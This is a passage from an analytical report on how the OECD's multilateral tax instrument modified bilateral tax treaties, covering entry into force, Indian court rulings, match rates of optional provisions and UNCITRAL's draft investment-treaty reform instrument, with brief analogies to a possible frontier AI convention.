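Article 17, which requires matching adjustments to affiliates' profits, is a milder case of overlap with older treaties. Some of those treaties only permit such an adjustment, or permit the two authorities to consult about it. According to the OECD, Article 17 does not replace these clauses, so they continue to apply unless they conflict with it. The instrument's new preamble text replaces the old wording if both states notify that wording, whether or not the two conflict. Otherwise, the new text is added beside the old, as the version reprinted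 by GAZT shows.

The drafters could not identify the old clauses by number because treaties number them differently. Royalties are in Article 12 of the OECD Model, for instance, but in Article 13 of the treaty between the UK and India. The instrument therefore describes each clause by its content, and each state supplies the numbers for its own treaties.

Such descriptions work because most tax treaties follow the OECD Model or the closely related United Nations model for treaties between developed and developing countries. Negotiators have changed rates, thresholds and numbering, but a typical treaty still has recognisable clauses on dividends, agents and disputes. The drafters could therefore describe each type of clause once and expect to find it in most treaties. They still had to adjust some measures, such as the new holding period for reduced tax on dividends, which was written for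 the ownership thresholds and rates in the OECD Model and had to be reworded to fit treaties with other figures. A convention on frontier AI could use the same method only if the bilateral arrangements it changed had clauses similar enough to describe in common terms.

### When the changes take effect

Under Article 34, a period of three calendar months begins when a state deposits its ratification, and the instrument enters into force for that state on the first day of the month after the period ends. Finland deposited its ratification on 25 February 2019, so the instrument entered into force there on 1 June.

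Article 35 then sets the dates on which changes to a particular treaty begin to affect taxpayers, counting from a starting day when the instrument is in force for both states. Taxes withheld at source, such as a tax on an outgoing royalty, normally change from the start of the next calendar year. Other taxes change for taxable periods that begin at least six months after the starting day. For Ireland and Luxembourg, the starting day was 1 August 2019, so the changes apply to withholding taxes from 1 January 2020 and to other taxes for taxable periods beginning on or after 1 February 2020. The improved dispute procedure in Article 16 applies sooner, generally covering any case that a taxpayer presents from the starting day, even if the case concerns an earlier tax year.

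A state can adapt some of these dates to its own tax year, so a change may take effect at different times in the two states. Article 35(7) also lets states that need further domestic approval make a reservation. The timetable for both states then starts 30 days after the depositary receives notice that the reserving state has completed its procedures for the treaty in question.

Germany, Sweden and Switzerland have all made this reservation. The German parliament ratified the instrument in 2020, but Germany needs a second law setting out the resulting changes to its treaties. Sweden incorporates each tax treaty through a separate statute, so its parliament has to amend each statute. Sweden listed 64 treaties, but by the end of April 2025 it had brought the instrument's changes into effect for none of them and was amending treaties bilaterally.

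The Swiss government was uncertain whether the instrument amends a treaty or only coexists with it, so it decided to list only treaties whose other party agrees that the instrument amends them and will agree in writing on the resulting wording. Switzerland listed 12 treaties on this basis. By the end of April 2025 it had reached written agreements on the wording with Iceland, the Czech Republic, Lithuania and Luxembourg.

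### Who decides what the combined treaty means

Many tax authorities publish synthesised texts as reading aids. Ireland and Luxembourg agreed on theirs, but other governments often write them alone. Pötgens and colleagues counted 34 such texts from the UK as of 30 April 2025. The UK presented 21 as an understanding shared with the partner, two as its own view after consultation and the other 11 as simply its own view. France had published 61 and Japan 39, all unilaterally. India described its text of the treaty with France as a shared understanding, but France described its own as unilateral.

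Pötgens and colleagues would prefer one consolidated text for each treaty, with the new provisions merged into the old articles. The OECD objects that a merged text would misrepresent the instrument, which doesn't rewrite treaties. As an alternative, Pötgens and colleagues suggest that both states could ratify the synthesised text. That would leave a single version with legal force, but each pair of states would have to agree on and approve it, which is much of the work the instrument was meant to avoid.

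Under Article 32, the tax authorities of two treaty partners settle questions about the meaning of their own treaty, as changed by the instrument, through the treaty's existing mutual agreement procedure. A Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states bound by the instrument, may take up questions about the instrument itself. In May 2021 it issued an opinion confirming how the four compatibility clauses work. The opinion was useful because the instrument does not explain the clauses' effects, and until then only the OECD's explanatory statement had done so.

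Neither forum has the final say in a taxpayer's case. Dutch and Italian courts do not consider themselves bound by an agreement between tax authorities on how to read a treaty, and a British court may consider such an agreement but need not follow it. A synthesised text can still carry weight in practice. In a 2024 case between the software company Oracle and the Australian tax commissioner, both sides relied on the text for the treaty between Australia and Ireland, and the Federal Court attached it to the judgment. At the time, Pötgens and colleagues knew of no other case in their own countries on interpreting the instrument.

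Judges also have to interpret words that the instrument leaves undefined. Article 2(2) gives such a word the meaning it has under the covered agreement, unless the context requires another. Many tax treaties define such words by the domestic law of the state applying the treaty, so the same word in the instrument can have different meanings under different treaties. The principal purpose test depends on whether someone made an "arrangement" to obtain a benefit. If the old treaty never used that word, Article 2(2), read literally, supplies no meaning for it. Pötgens and colleagues suggest treating the word as if it were now part of the old treaty.

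### Whether the changes bind inside each country

In the Netherlands, France and Japan, tax treaties can apply directly once ratified. In the UK, Australia and India, they also need a domestic legal act. This difference usually has little practical effect on the instrument, but in India it has led tribunals to reject the principal purpose test altogether.

Under Section 90(1) of India's Income-tax Act, the government implements tax treaties by publishing a notice in the official gazette. India ratified the instrument in June 2019 and published a single notice that August for all the treaties it had listed. Tax officers later used the principal purpose test to deny treaty benefits to Irish companies that leased aircraft to the airline IndiGo. On 13 August 2025, the Mumbai bench of the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal ruled for the lessors. *Article 8 of India-Ireland DTAA* (Punjabi, Jain and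 Bhatt, 2026) summarises the ruling as finding that the instrument had not modified the India-Ireland treaty because the government had published no specific notice for it.

The tribunal relied on a Supreme Court judgment involving Nestlé, which concerned promises in Indian treaties to extend to one partner any better terms that India later gave certain other states. The court held that such terms do not become Indian law until the government publishes a separate notice. International Tax Review's *MFN argument comes back to bite Indian tax department on the MLI* notes that the tax department had argued for this rule. The rule helped the department when taxpayers were claiming extra benefits, but the lessors could now use it against the department.

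In response, the department argued that the instrument only modifies existing concessions to curb avoidance, and that India had previously used single notices for multilateral agreements, including a South Asian one in 2011 (KPMG, 2025). It also argued that the compatibility clauses make the changes article by article without a further protocol, as the legal commentary site TaxGuru explained in July 2026. The tribunal replied that a notice is necessary whenever the law changes, however the change comes about. The department could not rely on the synthesised text either. Saraf and Partners' *Non-enforceability of Multilateral Instrument for Tax Treaty benefit denial without valid notification* reports that the tribunal regarded it as a compilation to help readers, not a source of enforceable law.

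Alvarez & Marsal's *Separate Notification Required To Invoke MLI* (2025) describes a case brought by Kosi Aviation Leasing in which the Delhi bench followed the Mumbai ruling. A third aircraft lessor won on the same ground in February 2026. RegFollower reports that the Mumbai ruling was appealed to the High Court, and TaxGuru still treated the issue as unresolved in July 2026. The High Court may not have to resolve it in the Mumbai case, because the tribunal also found that the Irish lessors had genuine commercial substance, so they would have kept their benefits even if the principal purpose test had applied.

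Bloomberg Government's *India Court Decisions on MLI Require Separate Notifications* warns that partner states could enforce the instrument's provisions while India could not, if higher courts uphold the tribunals on the need for a separate notice. Ireland, for example, could use the principal purpose test to refuse a benefit to an Indian company, but India could not use it against an Irish company. The instrument makes most of its reservations mutual to avoid this kind of imbalance. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so India would still owe its partners the changes it had accepted.

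The government could publish a notice for each treaty, although it is unclear whether this would cover earlier years. It can also amend a treaty bilaterally and publish a notice of the amendment. It did this for the Mauritius treaty, publishing a notice on 13 October 2026 of an amendment that adds a principal purpose test, according to India Briefing's *India-Mauritius Tax Treaty Update* (2026).

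### Changing course and leaving

Article 28(9) lets a party withdraw a reservation or replace it with a narrower one at any time, and the change takes effect after a waiting period. A party generally cannot add a reservation or widen one. In 2023, for example, Finland withdrew its reservation against Article 9, which concerns sales of shares in companies that mainly own land. The withdrawal, which Finland cannot reverse, allowed Article 9 to apply to its treaties with partners whose choices matched.

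Under a narrow exception, a state that later lists another treaty may make a permitted reservation at that time if the treaty is the first to fall within the reservation's scope. Without this exception, the state might hesitate to list the treaty.

The one-way rule protects partners, since no government can unilaterally take back a provision that another relies on. It also makes governments more careful about what they accept. This caution may do little harm with tax provisions, whose effects are fairly predictable. A government deciding whether to share test results on frontier AI models would have a harder choice, because it could not know which results would be sensitive a few years later. It might therefore keep a reservation that it would have dropped if it could try the provision first.

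Article 30 lets two states amend a covered agreement by mutual consent after the instrument has modified it. The Netherlands and Belgium at first did not list their 2001 treaty as a covered agreement because they were negotiating a replacement. They later listed it, so the instrument's changes applied from January 2022. In June 2023 they signed a new treaty that includes the minimum standards.

Even Pötgens and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether two states could use Article 30 to remove a minimum standard. A minority argues that this would defeat the instrument's purpose and would therefore be unlawful. Others see no such limit in Article 30. They think the amendment would be valid, although the two states would break a political commitment and could expect criticism in the Inclusive Framework's reviews. None of the group expects many states to try it, given the broad international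 support for the standards.

Under Article 37, a party may leave the instrument at any time by notifying the depositary, and the withdrawal takes effect the day the notice arrives. But if the instrument was already in force for both states in a bilateral treaty before that day, the treaty stays as modified. To restore the old rules, the departing state has to negotiate with each treaty partner separately.

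## What the matching produced across the tax treaties

In May 2026 Montenegro became the 91st jurisdiction to ratify the tax instrument. According to OECD figures reported by RegFollower, the instrument had by then changed more than 1,600 bilateral tax treaties and would change about 400 more once every signatory had ratified. The OECD's *Montenegro signs the multilateral BEPS Convention* (2025) reports 107 signatories, so 16 had signed but not ratified. The total may still grow, since Brazil signed in October 2025 and RegFollower reports that a German law of June 2026 adds treaties to Germany's list.

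These numbers measure how widely the instrument reached, so they count a treaty that gained only the minimum standards the same as one that gained a dozen provisions. The instrument reached widely, at least by the standards of tax diplomacy, but was much less successful at getting optional provisions into treaties.

### How many treaties changed

In October 2022 the OECD announced that the instrument covered around 1,850 treaties. Vergouwen and colleagues checked this against the instrument's definition of a covered agreement. They started from a database run by IBFD, a tax research publisher, which listed 3,484 treaties in force that month. They looked up each state's ratification and treaty list in the OECD's records and coded the results by hand. They found 1,231 covered agreements at the end of 2022, or 35 percent of all tax treaties.

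Vergouwen and colleagues could also explain the OECD's figure. They got 1,843 by adding treaties that both states had listed but for which at least one had not yet ratified the instrument. The OECD had in effect counted about 610 treaties that the instrument had not changed, which made its total about 50 percent too high. Vergouwen and colleagues object to counting these treaties partly because a state may alter its list between signing and ratifying. The OECD's recent announcements give separate figures for treaties already changed and treaties still waiting, although the November 2025 one still opens with a combined total of over 2,000.

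Changes to a covered treaty may not yet affect any taxpayer, because they take effect only after further waiting periods. At the end of 2022, the OECD's database showed changes in effect for 931 treaties and IBFD's showed them for 966. The two databases disagreed about 159 treaties, roughly one in eight of those covered. Only IBFD's showed changes in effect for 97 of them, and only the OECD's for the other 62. A tax adviser could therefore get a different answer about whether the new rules applied depending on which database they checked. Vergouwen and colleagues expect most of these disagreements to disappear as the waiting periods run out. In 53 cases, however, the OECD's database lacked a notice that a state had completed its domestic procedures.

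### How long states took to ratify

States that had ratified by the end of 2022 took about 27 months on average to do so after signing. This average leaves out the slowest states, the 21 signatories that had still not ratified an average of 37 months after signing.

The time from signature to ratification varied widely. According to the OECD's *Signatories and Parties to the Multilateral Convention* (2025), Thailand took seven weeks in 2022, while Peru took almost seven years and Argentina more than eight. Six governments that signed at the Paris ceremony in June 2017 (Colombia, Fiji, Gabon, Italy, Kuwait and Türkiye) still had not ratified almost nine years later, when the Dutch Treaty Database recorded Montenegro's ratification. The average is also a poor guide to any one state. Vergouwen and colleagues used the 37-month figure to estimate that Mongolia, then the newest signatory, might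 ratify around November 2025, but it ratified in September 2024.

Even a state that ratifies quickly waits for its treaties to change. According to Orbitax's *BEPS MLI in Force for Montenegro*, the changes to that country's treaties generally begin on 1 January 2027 for withholding taxes, and for other taxes with taxable periods starting on or after 1 March. Montenegro is one of the faster cases, yet these dates are more than a year after it signed, and they assume that the treaty partner has already ratified.

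### Who joined

Participation was uneven. Vergouwen and colleagues sorted the signatories by continent as of 31 December 2022, counting territories such as Jersey as states:

| Continent | States | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 44 | 44 | 42 |
| Asia | 48 | 24 | 19 |
| South America | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| North America | 23 | 7 | 5 |
| Oceania | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Africa | 54 | 15 | 8 |

High-income signatories were also more likely to have ratified, with 53 of 55 having done so, compared with 24 of the 43 poorer ones. How serious this gap is depends on whether one counts governments or economic output. The instrument had reached only about half of the world's governments but most of its economy, since the states that had not signed, excluding the United States, produced only 9 percent of world output.

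Hohmann, Merlo and Riedel (2025) found in *Multilateral tax treaty revision to combat tax avoidance* that states with more capable tax systems, as measured by a World Bank score for the ease of paying taxes, were more likely to use the instrument. So were states that received more of their foreign investment through conduit countries, and so had more to gain from rules against treaty shopping. The economists suggest that a weak tax authority gives up more when it assigns staff to treaty-shopping cases, because it has few to spare. Joining also has administrative costs, which may weigh more on a small authority.

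Oguttu (2018), in *Should Developing Countries Sign the OECD Multilateral Instrument*, gives developing countries further reasons to hesitate. Most had little part in designing the package, and the instrument is complicated to apply. The OECD Model also tends to favour the country where a company is resident over the country where it earns its income, and the instrument does not change this. Oguttu still recommends signing, because renegotiating every treaty would cost developing countries more, but advises them to watch what their partners choose before making their own choices.

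That is sensible advice for one government, but it works less well if many governments follow it, because a provision applies to a treaty only when both sides have accepted it. The one-way rule on reservations makes waiting even more attractive.

### Why conduit states joined early

All the conduit countries in the data signed early and listed most of their treaties, even though they profit from treaty shopping. Mauritius, for example, has many treaties with African and South Asian countries, which companies have used to route investment between those regions and the West. It signed in July 2017, a month after the Paris ceremony. The Tax Justice Network's *Half measures mean Mauritius will continue to be a tax haven* (2017) doubted that this would change much. The campaign group had some reason for doubt, because a conduit state can sign and still leave an important treaty to bilateral talks.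 India's treaty with Mauritius got its principal purpose test from a bilateral amendment.

Hohmann and colleagues propose a different explanation, which does not depend on conduit states acting in bad faith. The new rules are harder on companies that exist only on paper than on companies with real staff and offices. A group that wants to keep its treaty benefits can therefore move some real business to the conduit country, like the group in HMRC's example that set up a research centre in Country A. On this account, a conduit country can gain jobs and investment from rules against treaty shopping, so it has good reason to accept them.

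The data fit this explanation. Multinational groups appear to have increased their real activity in conduit countries, while investment flowing through those countries fell moderately at most. Hohmann and colleagues conclude that treaty shopping has "to date, not significantly dropped."

This finding may miss slower effects, because the first changes took effect only in 2019 and many treaties changed later or not at all. The measure is also ambiguous. If a group moves research staff to Country A, some of the investment that still passes through Country A has real activity behind it, as the reformers wanted. But the country where the income arises may be no better off, because it still can't withhold tax on the payment. Real activity doesn't guarantee protection from the new rules either, and how much it offers will depend on tax inspectors and judges. Hohmann's summary describes the rules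 as applying only where saving tax was the sole purpose of an arrangement, but the principal purpose test can apply if obtaining the treaty benefit was one of the main purposes.

### Why optional provisions rarely matched

An optional provision changes a treaty only if both states accept it, so the share of treaties it changes can be much smaller than the share of states that accept it. Suppose ten states all have treaties with one another, which makes 45 treaties, and six of the states accept a provision. It changes only the 15 treaties among those six, so a provision that 60 percent of the states accepted reaches 33 percent of the treaties.

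If *k* out of *n* states accept a provision, the share of pairs in which both accept it is *k*(*k* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]. When there are many states, this is close to *s*², where *s* is the share of states that accept. A provision accepted by half the states therefore applies to about a quarter of the pairs, and one accepted by a third applies to about a ninth. The same arithmetic would apply to optional duties in a convention on frontier AI.

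The formula assumes that a state's choice is unrelated to its partners' choices and to how many treaties it has. Ratification gives a first check, since it also requires both states to act. At the end of 2022, 79 of 100 signatories had ratified, so random pairing predicts that 62 percent of the treaties listed by two signatories would have changed. In fact, 1,231 of 1,843 had changed, or 67 percent. The difference is probably because the early ratifiers were mostly rich European states, which tend to have treaties with each other.

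Article 10, which denies treaty benefits for certain income that a company earns through a lightly taxed branch in a third country, is a harder test. Hohmann's summary for the ICTD uses the choices in the OECD's database on 8 June 2021, including the provisional choices of states that had not ratified. By then 29 states had accepted Article 10, and it matched in 141 treaties. The signature dates in the OECD list show 95 signatories on that day, so 31 percent had accepted the article. If signatories were paired at random, it would match in 9.1 percent of the treaties.

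The summary doesn't give the total number of treaties, but two OECD figures suggest a range. Angel Gurría, who led the OECD until 2021, spoke of more than 1,650 treaties in a remark quoted on the OECD's page about the instrument. By the end of 2022, after five more states had signed, the total was 1,843. If the pairing were random, about 150 to 168 treaties would have Article 10. The actual number is 141, which is 6 to 16 percent lower.

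So the formula comes fairly close, and the choice of 29 states explains most of the low result. One of several possible causes of the shortfall is that the 29 states form 406 pairs, but only 141 pairs had a treaty that both states had listed. Among the 13 high-income states, 42 percent of pairs had one, compared with 28 percent among the 16 poorer states. A provision that appeals to states with few treaties can take effect in fewer treaties.

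Article 10 also shows that a default may have little effect. It applies unless a state reserves against it, and about two-thirds of the signatories did so. These states had experts who understood the provision, and they chose to exclude it. A default probably matters more for governments that have not thought about a provision, but few governments ratify a tax treaty without considering what it contains.

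### Opposed interests and shared ones

The formula can be badly wrong when a provision helps one kind of state at the expense of another. Consider a rule that lets the country where a foreign company does business tax more of the company's profits. Countries that mostly receive foreign investment will tend to like it, and countries whose companies mostly invest abroad will not. Suppose half of all states are of each kind, and 80 percent of the first kind accept the rule but only 20 percent of the second. Half of all states have accepted, so the formula predicts matches in 25 percent of treaties.

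The chance of a match is 64 percent between two states that receive investment, 4 percent between two that send it, and 16 percent (0.8 × 0.2) between one of each. If treaties linked states regardless of kind, the average would again be 25 percent. But the rule matters most where investment flows mainly in one direction, and there the chance is 16 percent. If most treaties link a sender with a receiver, the overall rate also moves towards 16 percent.

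The instrument's provisions on permanent establishments are the clearest real example. Poorer states were significantly more likely to accept them than rich ones, according to Hohmann's summary, and the provisions rarely took effect in treaties that involved a rich state. Ivanova (2018) reports in *The Multilateral Instrument* that only 12 of 78 signatories accepted all of these reforms. If signatories were paired at random, both states would have accepted all of them in about 2 percent of pairs.

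Ivanova examines the positions that the UK and Australia filed when they signed. The UK rejected Article 12, on sales staff and agents, and Article 14, on splitting up building contracts. Australia rejected Articles 12 and 13 and excluded work on natural resources from Article 14. Reservations are mutual, so both governments also gave up using these rules against foreign companies at home. That should have discouraged them, but both could still reach those companies through a domestic diverted profits tax, and Australia also had a special anti-avoidance law for multinationals. Ivanova argues that the two governments could tax foreign groups under their own laws while their own companies abroad stayed outside the new treaty rules.

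Australia said instead that it was unclear how others would interpret the new wording. Both explanations may be true. Either way, mutual reservations are a weaker incentive to accept a rule when a state can get much of the same benefit through domestic law without giving its partners anything.

Arbitration, by contrast, matched more often than chance would suggest, because the states that chose it were nearly all rich and tended to have treaties with one another. It reached 15 percent of treaties in June 2021. Random pairing among 95 signatories would have given only 12.6 percent, even if all 34 jurisdictions that had chosen arbitration by November 2025 had done so by June 2021. Matching works best among states that already want the same thing, and for arbitration those were mainly the states whose companies had the most foreign income to protect. Hohmann also notes that less developed tax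 administrations would find binding arbitration difficult to run.

A few of these matches failed at the last step, when one state objected to the other's limits on arbitration. The Dutch Treaty Database records no such objections, but the OECD's list links to two, from Australia and Canada, both against Denmark and apparently from October 2020.

### The absence of the United States

The United States has not signed the instrument. Kluwer Tax Blog's *Multilateral tax treaty* (2015), written before the text existed, reports one explanation from a comment at a congress of the International Fiscal Association, that the US was staying out because its treaties already had the limitation on benefits clauses the new rules drew on. In a preface to Oguttu's paper, Maya Forstater of the Center for Global Development notes that the US was carrying out the BEPS measures without the instrument.

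If so, the gap in protection against treaty shopping may be smaller than the gap in membership, since a state can also meet that minimum standard through bilateral talks. But the instrument covers much more than treaty shopping. A country that wants the new rules on sales staff or split contracts in its treaty with the US has to negotiate for them with a partner that can wait. Hohmann also points out that companies may still shop for treaties through countries outside the instrument.

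The optional design could do little about this. It lets a state decline terms it dislikes, which helps when those terms are keeping it out. The US seems to have stayed out for a different reason. It already had the clause it cared about most, and joining would mainly have added provisions its partners wanted.

### Faster than renegotiation

The best argument for the instrument is its speed. At the end of 2022, the OECD's founding members had 1,625 treaties in force, and 621 of them (38 percent) were covered agreements. Vergouwen and colleagues compare this with the 39 percent of those members' treaties that states had ever amended bilaterally by the end of 2019, in some cases over more than 80 years. The instrument reached about the same share in six years. The OECD aimed to change at least 2,000 treaties, and the instrument had covered 61 percent of that number in about a third of the 18.6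 years that a bilateral amendment takes on average.

The comparison slightly favours the instrument because it sets a burst of activity backed by the G20 against decades when most governments had no particular reason to hurry. The Kluwer Tax Blog argued in 2015 that, with the same political will, the 20 leading countries could amend their treaties with each other sooner than a multilateral treaty would bind them, and with less legal risk. That is plausible for 20 countries, which have at most 190 treaties between them, but much less so for the 1,231 treaties that the instrument covered by the end of 2022. The study also leaves out treaties that states updated bilaterally to meet the minimum standards, so it doesn't show how much of the reform came through the instrument.

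Critics accept that the instrument was quick but question what it achieved. Hohmann argues that leaving so many provisions optional kept the old obstacles in place. A state that would have rejected a change in bilateral negotiations because it helped the other state at its expense could now block the change with a reservation. On this view, the instrument made it easier for two states to record what they already agreed on but did not resolve their disagreements. The low uptake of the permanent establishment rules supports this view, as does the contrast with the principal purpose test, which most signatories accepted because they had to meet a minimum standard and the test was the simplest way to do so.

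Hohmann also gives the main reply to this criticism, which is that optional terms may be the reason so many states joined. Many developing countries refused to take part while binding arbitration was compulsory, and Oguttu's paper advises them to decline it because it would give away too much power over their own taxes. By November 2025, 73 of the 107 signatories had not chosen it. Some of them might have accepted arbitration to get the rest of the instrument, but it seems unlikely that most would have, and the minimum standards would not have applied to the treaties of any state that stayed out.

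## Attempts to reuse the design for investment treaties and later tax rules

Investment treaties were an obvious place to try the method again. Peat, Hailes and Zhao (2025), in *Mismatched commitments*, count 2,608 in force, most of them bilateral and many of them old. These treaties generally let foreign investors seek compensation from the host state for alleged breaches before international arbitrators instead of in that state's own courts. These investor–state arbitrations have usually been heard in private.

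### The Mauritius Convention

The first attempt to change investment treaties in bulk is slightly older than the tax instrument. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Rules on Transparency in 2013. As UNCITRAL's *Guidance on signature, ratification, acceptance, approval and accession* explains, the rules make the documents and awards in a case public and open the hearings, while protecting confidential information. By default, however, they apply only to cases run under UNCITRAL's arbitration rules and brought under treaties concluded from April 2014 onwards, which excluded almost every treaty that investors were then using.

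The Mauritius Convention, which opened for signature in March 2015, extends the transparency rules to older investment treaties. The Official Journal of the European Union reprinted it in 2025 as *United Nations Convention on Transparency in Treaty-based Investor-State Arbitration*. A state that joins brings in all its investment treaties from before 1 April 2014 except any it names for exclusion. By contrast, the tax instrument covers a treaty only if both states list it.

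If the state being sued and the investor's home state have both joined, the rules apply automatically. If only the state being sued has joined, they apply if the investor agrees, which UNCITRAL calls a "unilateral offer". One state's acceptance can be enough because the duty to conduct the case in public falls on the investor and the state being sued, so the investor's home state gives up very little.

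A party may exclude a particular treaty, a set of arbitration rules other than UNCITRAL's, or the unilateral offer. It may also refuse a revision of the transparency rules within six months of its adoption. Unlike the tax instrument, the convention lets a party add most exclusions after joining, but these take effect only after twelve months.

When the European Union joined the Convention on Transparency in Treaty-based Investor-State Arbitration in September 2025, it excluded some cases. Under its reservation, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU will not apply the convention when it defends an investor's claim against a member state that has not joined the convention, unless that state agrees. No member state has ratified the convention, so for now the exclusion covers claims against any of them. According to Peat and colleagues, the only older treaty in which the EU had accepted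 investor claims was the Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral agreement that the EU left in June 2025 but that protects existing investments for another twenty years.

Few governments have joined. UNCITRAL (2026) lists ten parties as of 1 September 2026: the EU, Australia, Benin, Bolivia, Cameroon, Canada, Gambia, Iraq, Mauritius and Switzerland. Another fifteen states have signed without ratifying. Of the eight governments that signed on the opening day, only Mauritius and Canada have ratified; Finland, France, Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States have not.

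Peat and colleagues found four older treaties in which both states had joined the Mauritius Convention on Transparency, or 0.15 percent of the investment treaties in force. They are Switzerland's treaties with Gambia and Mauritius and Canada's with Benin and Cameroon. The two Canadian treaties already gave the public access to documents. Investors have brought only one case under any of the four, and it settled in 2001.

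Nine states form 36 pairs, which would share about five investment treaties if the world's treaties were spread evenly among about 195 states, so four is roughly what one would expect. That figure leaves out the unilateral offer, which covers many more treaties. But investors have to accept that offer, and the wider record suggests that publicity is still rare. UNCITRAL's public registry had listed 33 cases since April 2014, a period in which investors filed nearly 800 publicly known ones.

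The reasons so few joined are not well studied. Peat and colleagues cite the arbitrator Alexis Mourre and Alexandre Vagenheim, who blame the convention being optional and think it needs a critical mass that includes major trading nations. An anonymous reviewer of Peat's article thought many governments considered the convention unimportant or had never considered it at all. That seems the likelier explanation for most of them. Joining is easy and the exclusions are generous, so few governments would have had to stay out to protect themselves. But they also lose nothing by staying out, whereas states in the tax project had lost revenue to recover and faced regular reviews of whether they had met the minimum standards.

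### A menu of reforms for investment treaties

In November 2017 UNCITRAL's Working Group III, a group of governments, began a much broader reform of investor–state arbitration, prompted by complaints about its cost and inconsistent decisions. Several governments suggested gathering the reforms in one treaty and pointed to the tax instrument and the Mauritius Convention as models. Nathalie Bravo had already compared the two in 2018 as ways of modifying treaties. In July 2024 the secretariat circulated a draft of the Multilateral Instrument on ISDS Reform, published in UNCITRAL's *Possible reform of investor-State dispute settlement (ISDS)* (2024).

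The draft is a short framework convention, with the reforms in separate protocols. Possible protocols include a code of conduct for arbitrators, provisions on mediation, procedural rules, an appeal mechanism, a permanent tribunal that could replace arbitrators appointed case by case, and the statute of an Advisory Centre to help poorer states with investment disputes.

A state first chooses which protocols to join. Within three months of joining each one, it files a list of the investment treaties it wants the protocol to modify and describes how each would change. A bilateral treaty changes only when both of its parties have joined the same protocol and listed the treaty under it. Where the protocol and the treaty conflict, the protocol prevails.

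The UNCITRAL draft resembles the tax instrument, with two large differences. Most of the tax provisions apply unless a state opts out, but each protocol in the draft applies only if a state opts in. The draft also has no counterpart to the tax instrument's minimum standards, so a state could join the framework convention without accepting any reform. Peat and colleagues, who are international lawyers, think the draft therefore omits the part of the tax instrument that worked best.

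### Five ways for choices to miss each other

Peat and colleagues describe five situations in which two states join the instrument but fail to reform their treaty, or reform it in a way that leaves its meaning unclear. They call these mismatched commitments.

In the simplest case, X joins only the code of conduct, Y joins only the appeal mechanism, and their treaty stays as it was. This could happen often, because countries' choices of optional provisions in the tax instrument rarely matched. Peat and colleagues updated the earlier data to July 2025 and counted 1,718 tax treaties that both parties had listed, somewhat more than the OECD's own figure. Article 5, on relief from double taxation, had changed only 123 of them. Article 13, the most successful optional provision, had changed only about a third.

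Peat and colleagues suggest that some protocols could apply to every party that does not opt out, or that some could be compulsory. They prefer compulsory protocols, and the tax record supports them, since most signatories opted out of Article 10 even though it applied by default. They acknowledge that a compulsory package might discourage states from joining, and cite Anthea Roberts and Taylor St John's observation that flexibility is fundamental to the UNCITRAL negotiators. Unlike the tax negotiators, governments at UNCITRAL are still working out most of the reforms that a compulsory package might contain.

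Two states may also join the same protocol while only one of them lists their treaty. Parties to the tax instrument listed 80 percent of their treaties on average, but some listed as few as 10 percent. Peat and colleagues suggest that governments may be avoiding paperwork or choosing their partners. Both sides had listed 1,718 of the 2,210 treaties between parties, or 78 percent. That share would be about 64 percent if each state listed 80 percent of its treaties without regard to its partners' choices, so partners in tax treaties tend to agree on what to list. The share may be lower for investment treaties, because each listing comes with a description of how the treaty would change.

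A state joining a protocol could instead be required to list all its treaties, with or without a right to remove some. Peat and colleagues would rather let states choose which treaties to list and make some protocols compulsory. They would switch to automatic listing, with a right to opt out, only if governments refuse to accept compulsory protocols. In either case, they want the Advisory Centre to help states prepare their filings, and they suggest making the Centre's statute one of the compulsory protocols. The statute would be the least controversial of these because it modifies no treaty, though it requires members to pay contributions.

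The tax instrument offers less guidance on investment treaties with many parties. The Energy Charter Treaty had 56 parties when the EU filed its first reservation in 2024. Under the 2024 draft, if two of them join a protocol and list that treaty but a third joins without listing it, the first two have only made an offer to the rest, and the treaty stays unchanged. In February 2025 delegates agreed that the text should let states that make matching filings modify such a treaty between themselves.

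Peat and colleagues support this change, but the Vienna Convention limits it. Some parties to a multilateral treaty may modify it among themselves only if the treaty does not prohibit this, the other parties keep their rights, and the change does not undermine the treaty's purpose. Even if the change were lawful, investors would face different procedures under the same treaty, depending on their nationality and the state they are suing.

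Two states can also agree to change a treaty but describe the change differently. One state might declare that the protocol replaces Articles 9 and 10, while the other declares that it only adds to them. It is unclear whether the two have agreed on anything. If they have, lawyers would probably treat the descriptions as rival interpretations, and arbitrators would have to choose between them. The UK and India have run into a version of this problem with the purpose tests in their tax treaty.

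The United States proposed preventing conflicting descriptions by accepting only joint filings. Other delegations replied that this would in effect make each state renegotiate with every partner, which the instrument was meant to avoid, and Peat and colleagues agree. Dropping the descriptions would also remove the conflict, but investors and arbitrators would then have to work out the combined text themselves. Peat and colleagues propose a form with fixed wording, on which a state could declare only that the protocol supplements certain articles or that it prevails over them. Two states that wanted to clarify more would have to do so together, through a procedure for binding joint interpretations that the EU has suggested.

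The last problem can arise even when the two filings match completely. The investment treaty may have a clause that restricts later changes, which an investor with a claim could use to argue that the reform is invalid. Peat and colleagues point to the 2024 treaty between India and the United Arab Emirates, which sets its own amendment procedure, and to the free trade agreement between South Korea and Colombia, which has a clause giving it priority over later treaties. They recommend a provision under which matching filings suspend any such clause as far as the protocol requires.

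That would not deal with every clause. A treaty between Ethiopia and Malaysia preserves rights that arose before a modification, which might let established investors keep using the old procedure. Peat and colleagues consider such clauses too rare to need a general rule and would leave them to joint interpretations. The instrument is still a draft, so there are no investment cases to show how tribunals would respond. The Indian rulings on aircraft leasing at least show that a private party will look for a formal defect in such a modification and can win on it.

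### Where the negotiations stand

The instrument still exists only as a draft, and the working group has spent most of its time on the reforms it would deliver. In January the group agreed that its provisions on how tribunals conduct a case would form part of a protocol that states can accept only as a package (UNCITRAL, 2026). This would prevent a mismatch in which two states choose different procedural rules and end up with none in common, but a government with a strong objection to one rule would have to decline all of them.

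In July 2026 the Commission adopted those provisions as a supplement to its arbitration rules, so parties to a dispute can use them without waiting for the instrument. The eleven provisions cover matters such as evidence, costs and outside funding of claims. The Commission also finalized the statute of the Advisory Centre and sent it to the UN General Assembly. ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), written by observers from a Moscow research centre, reports that governments left out the Advisory Centre's location because they could not decide between Bangkok and Rabat.

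The most ambitious reforms, a permanent tribunal and an appellate tribunal, remain under negotiation. The group still has to decide how the new procedural rules will fit with existing clauses in investment treaties, the subject of the fourth mismatch. According to ICLRC's *Progress of ISDS Reform*, the group plans to finish in 2027, ten years after it started.

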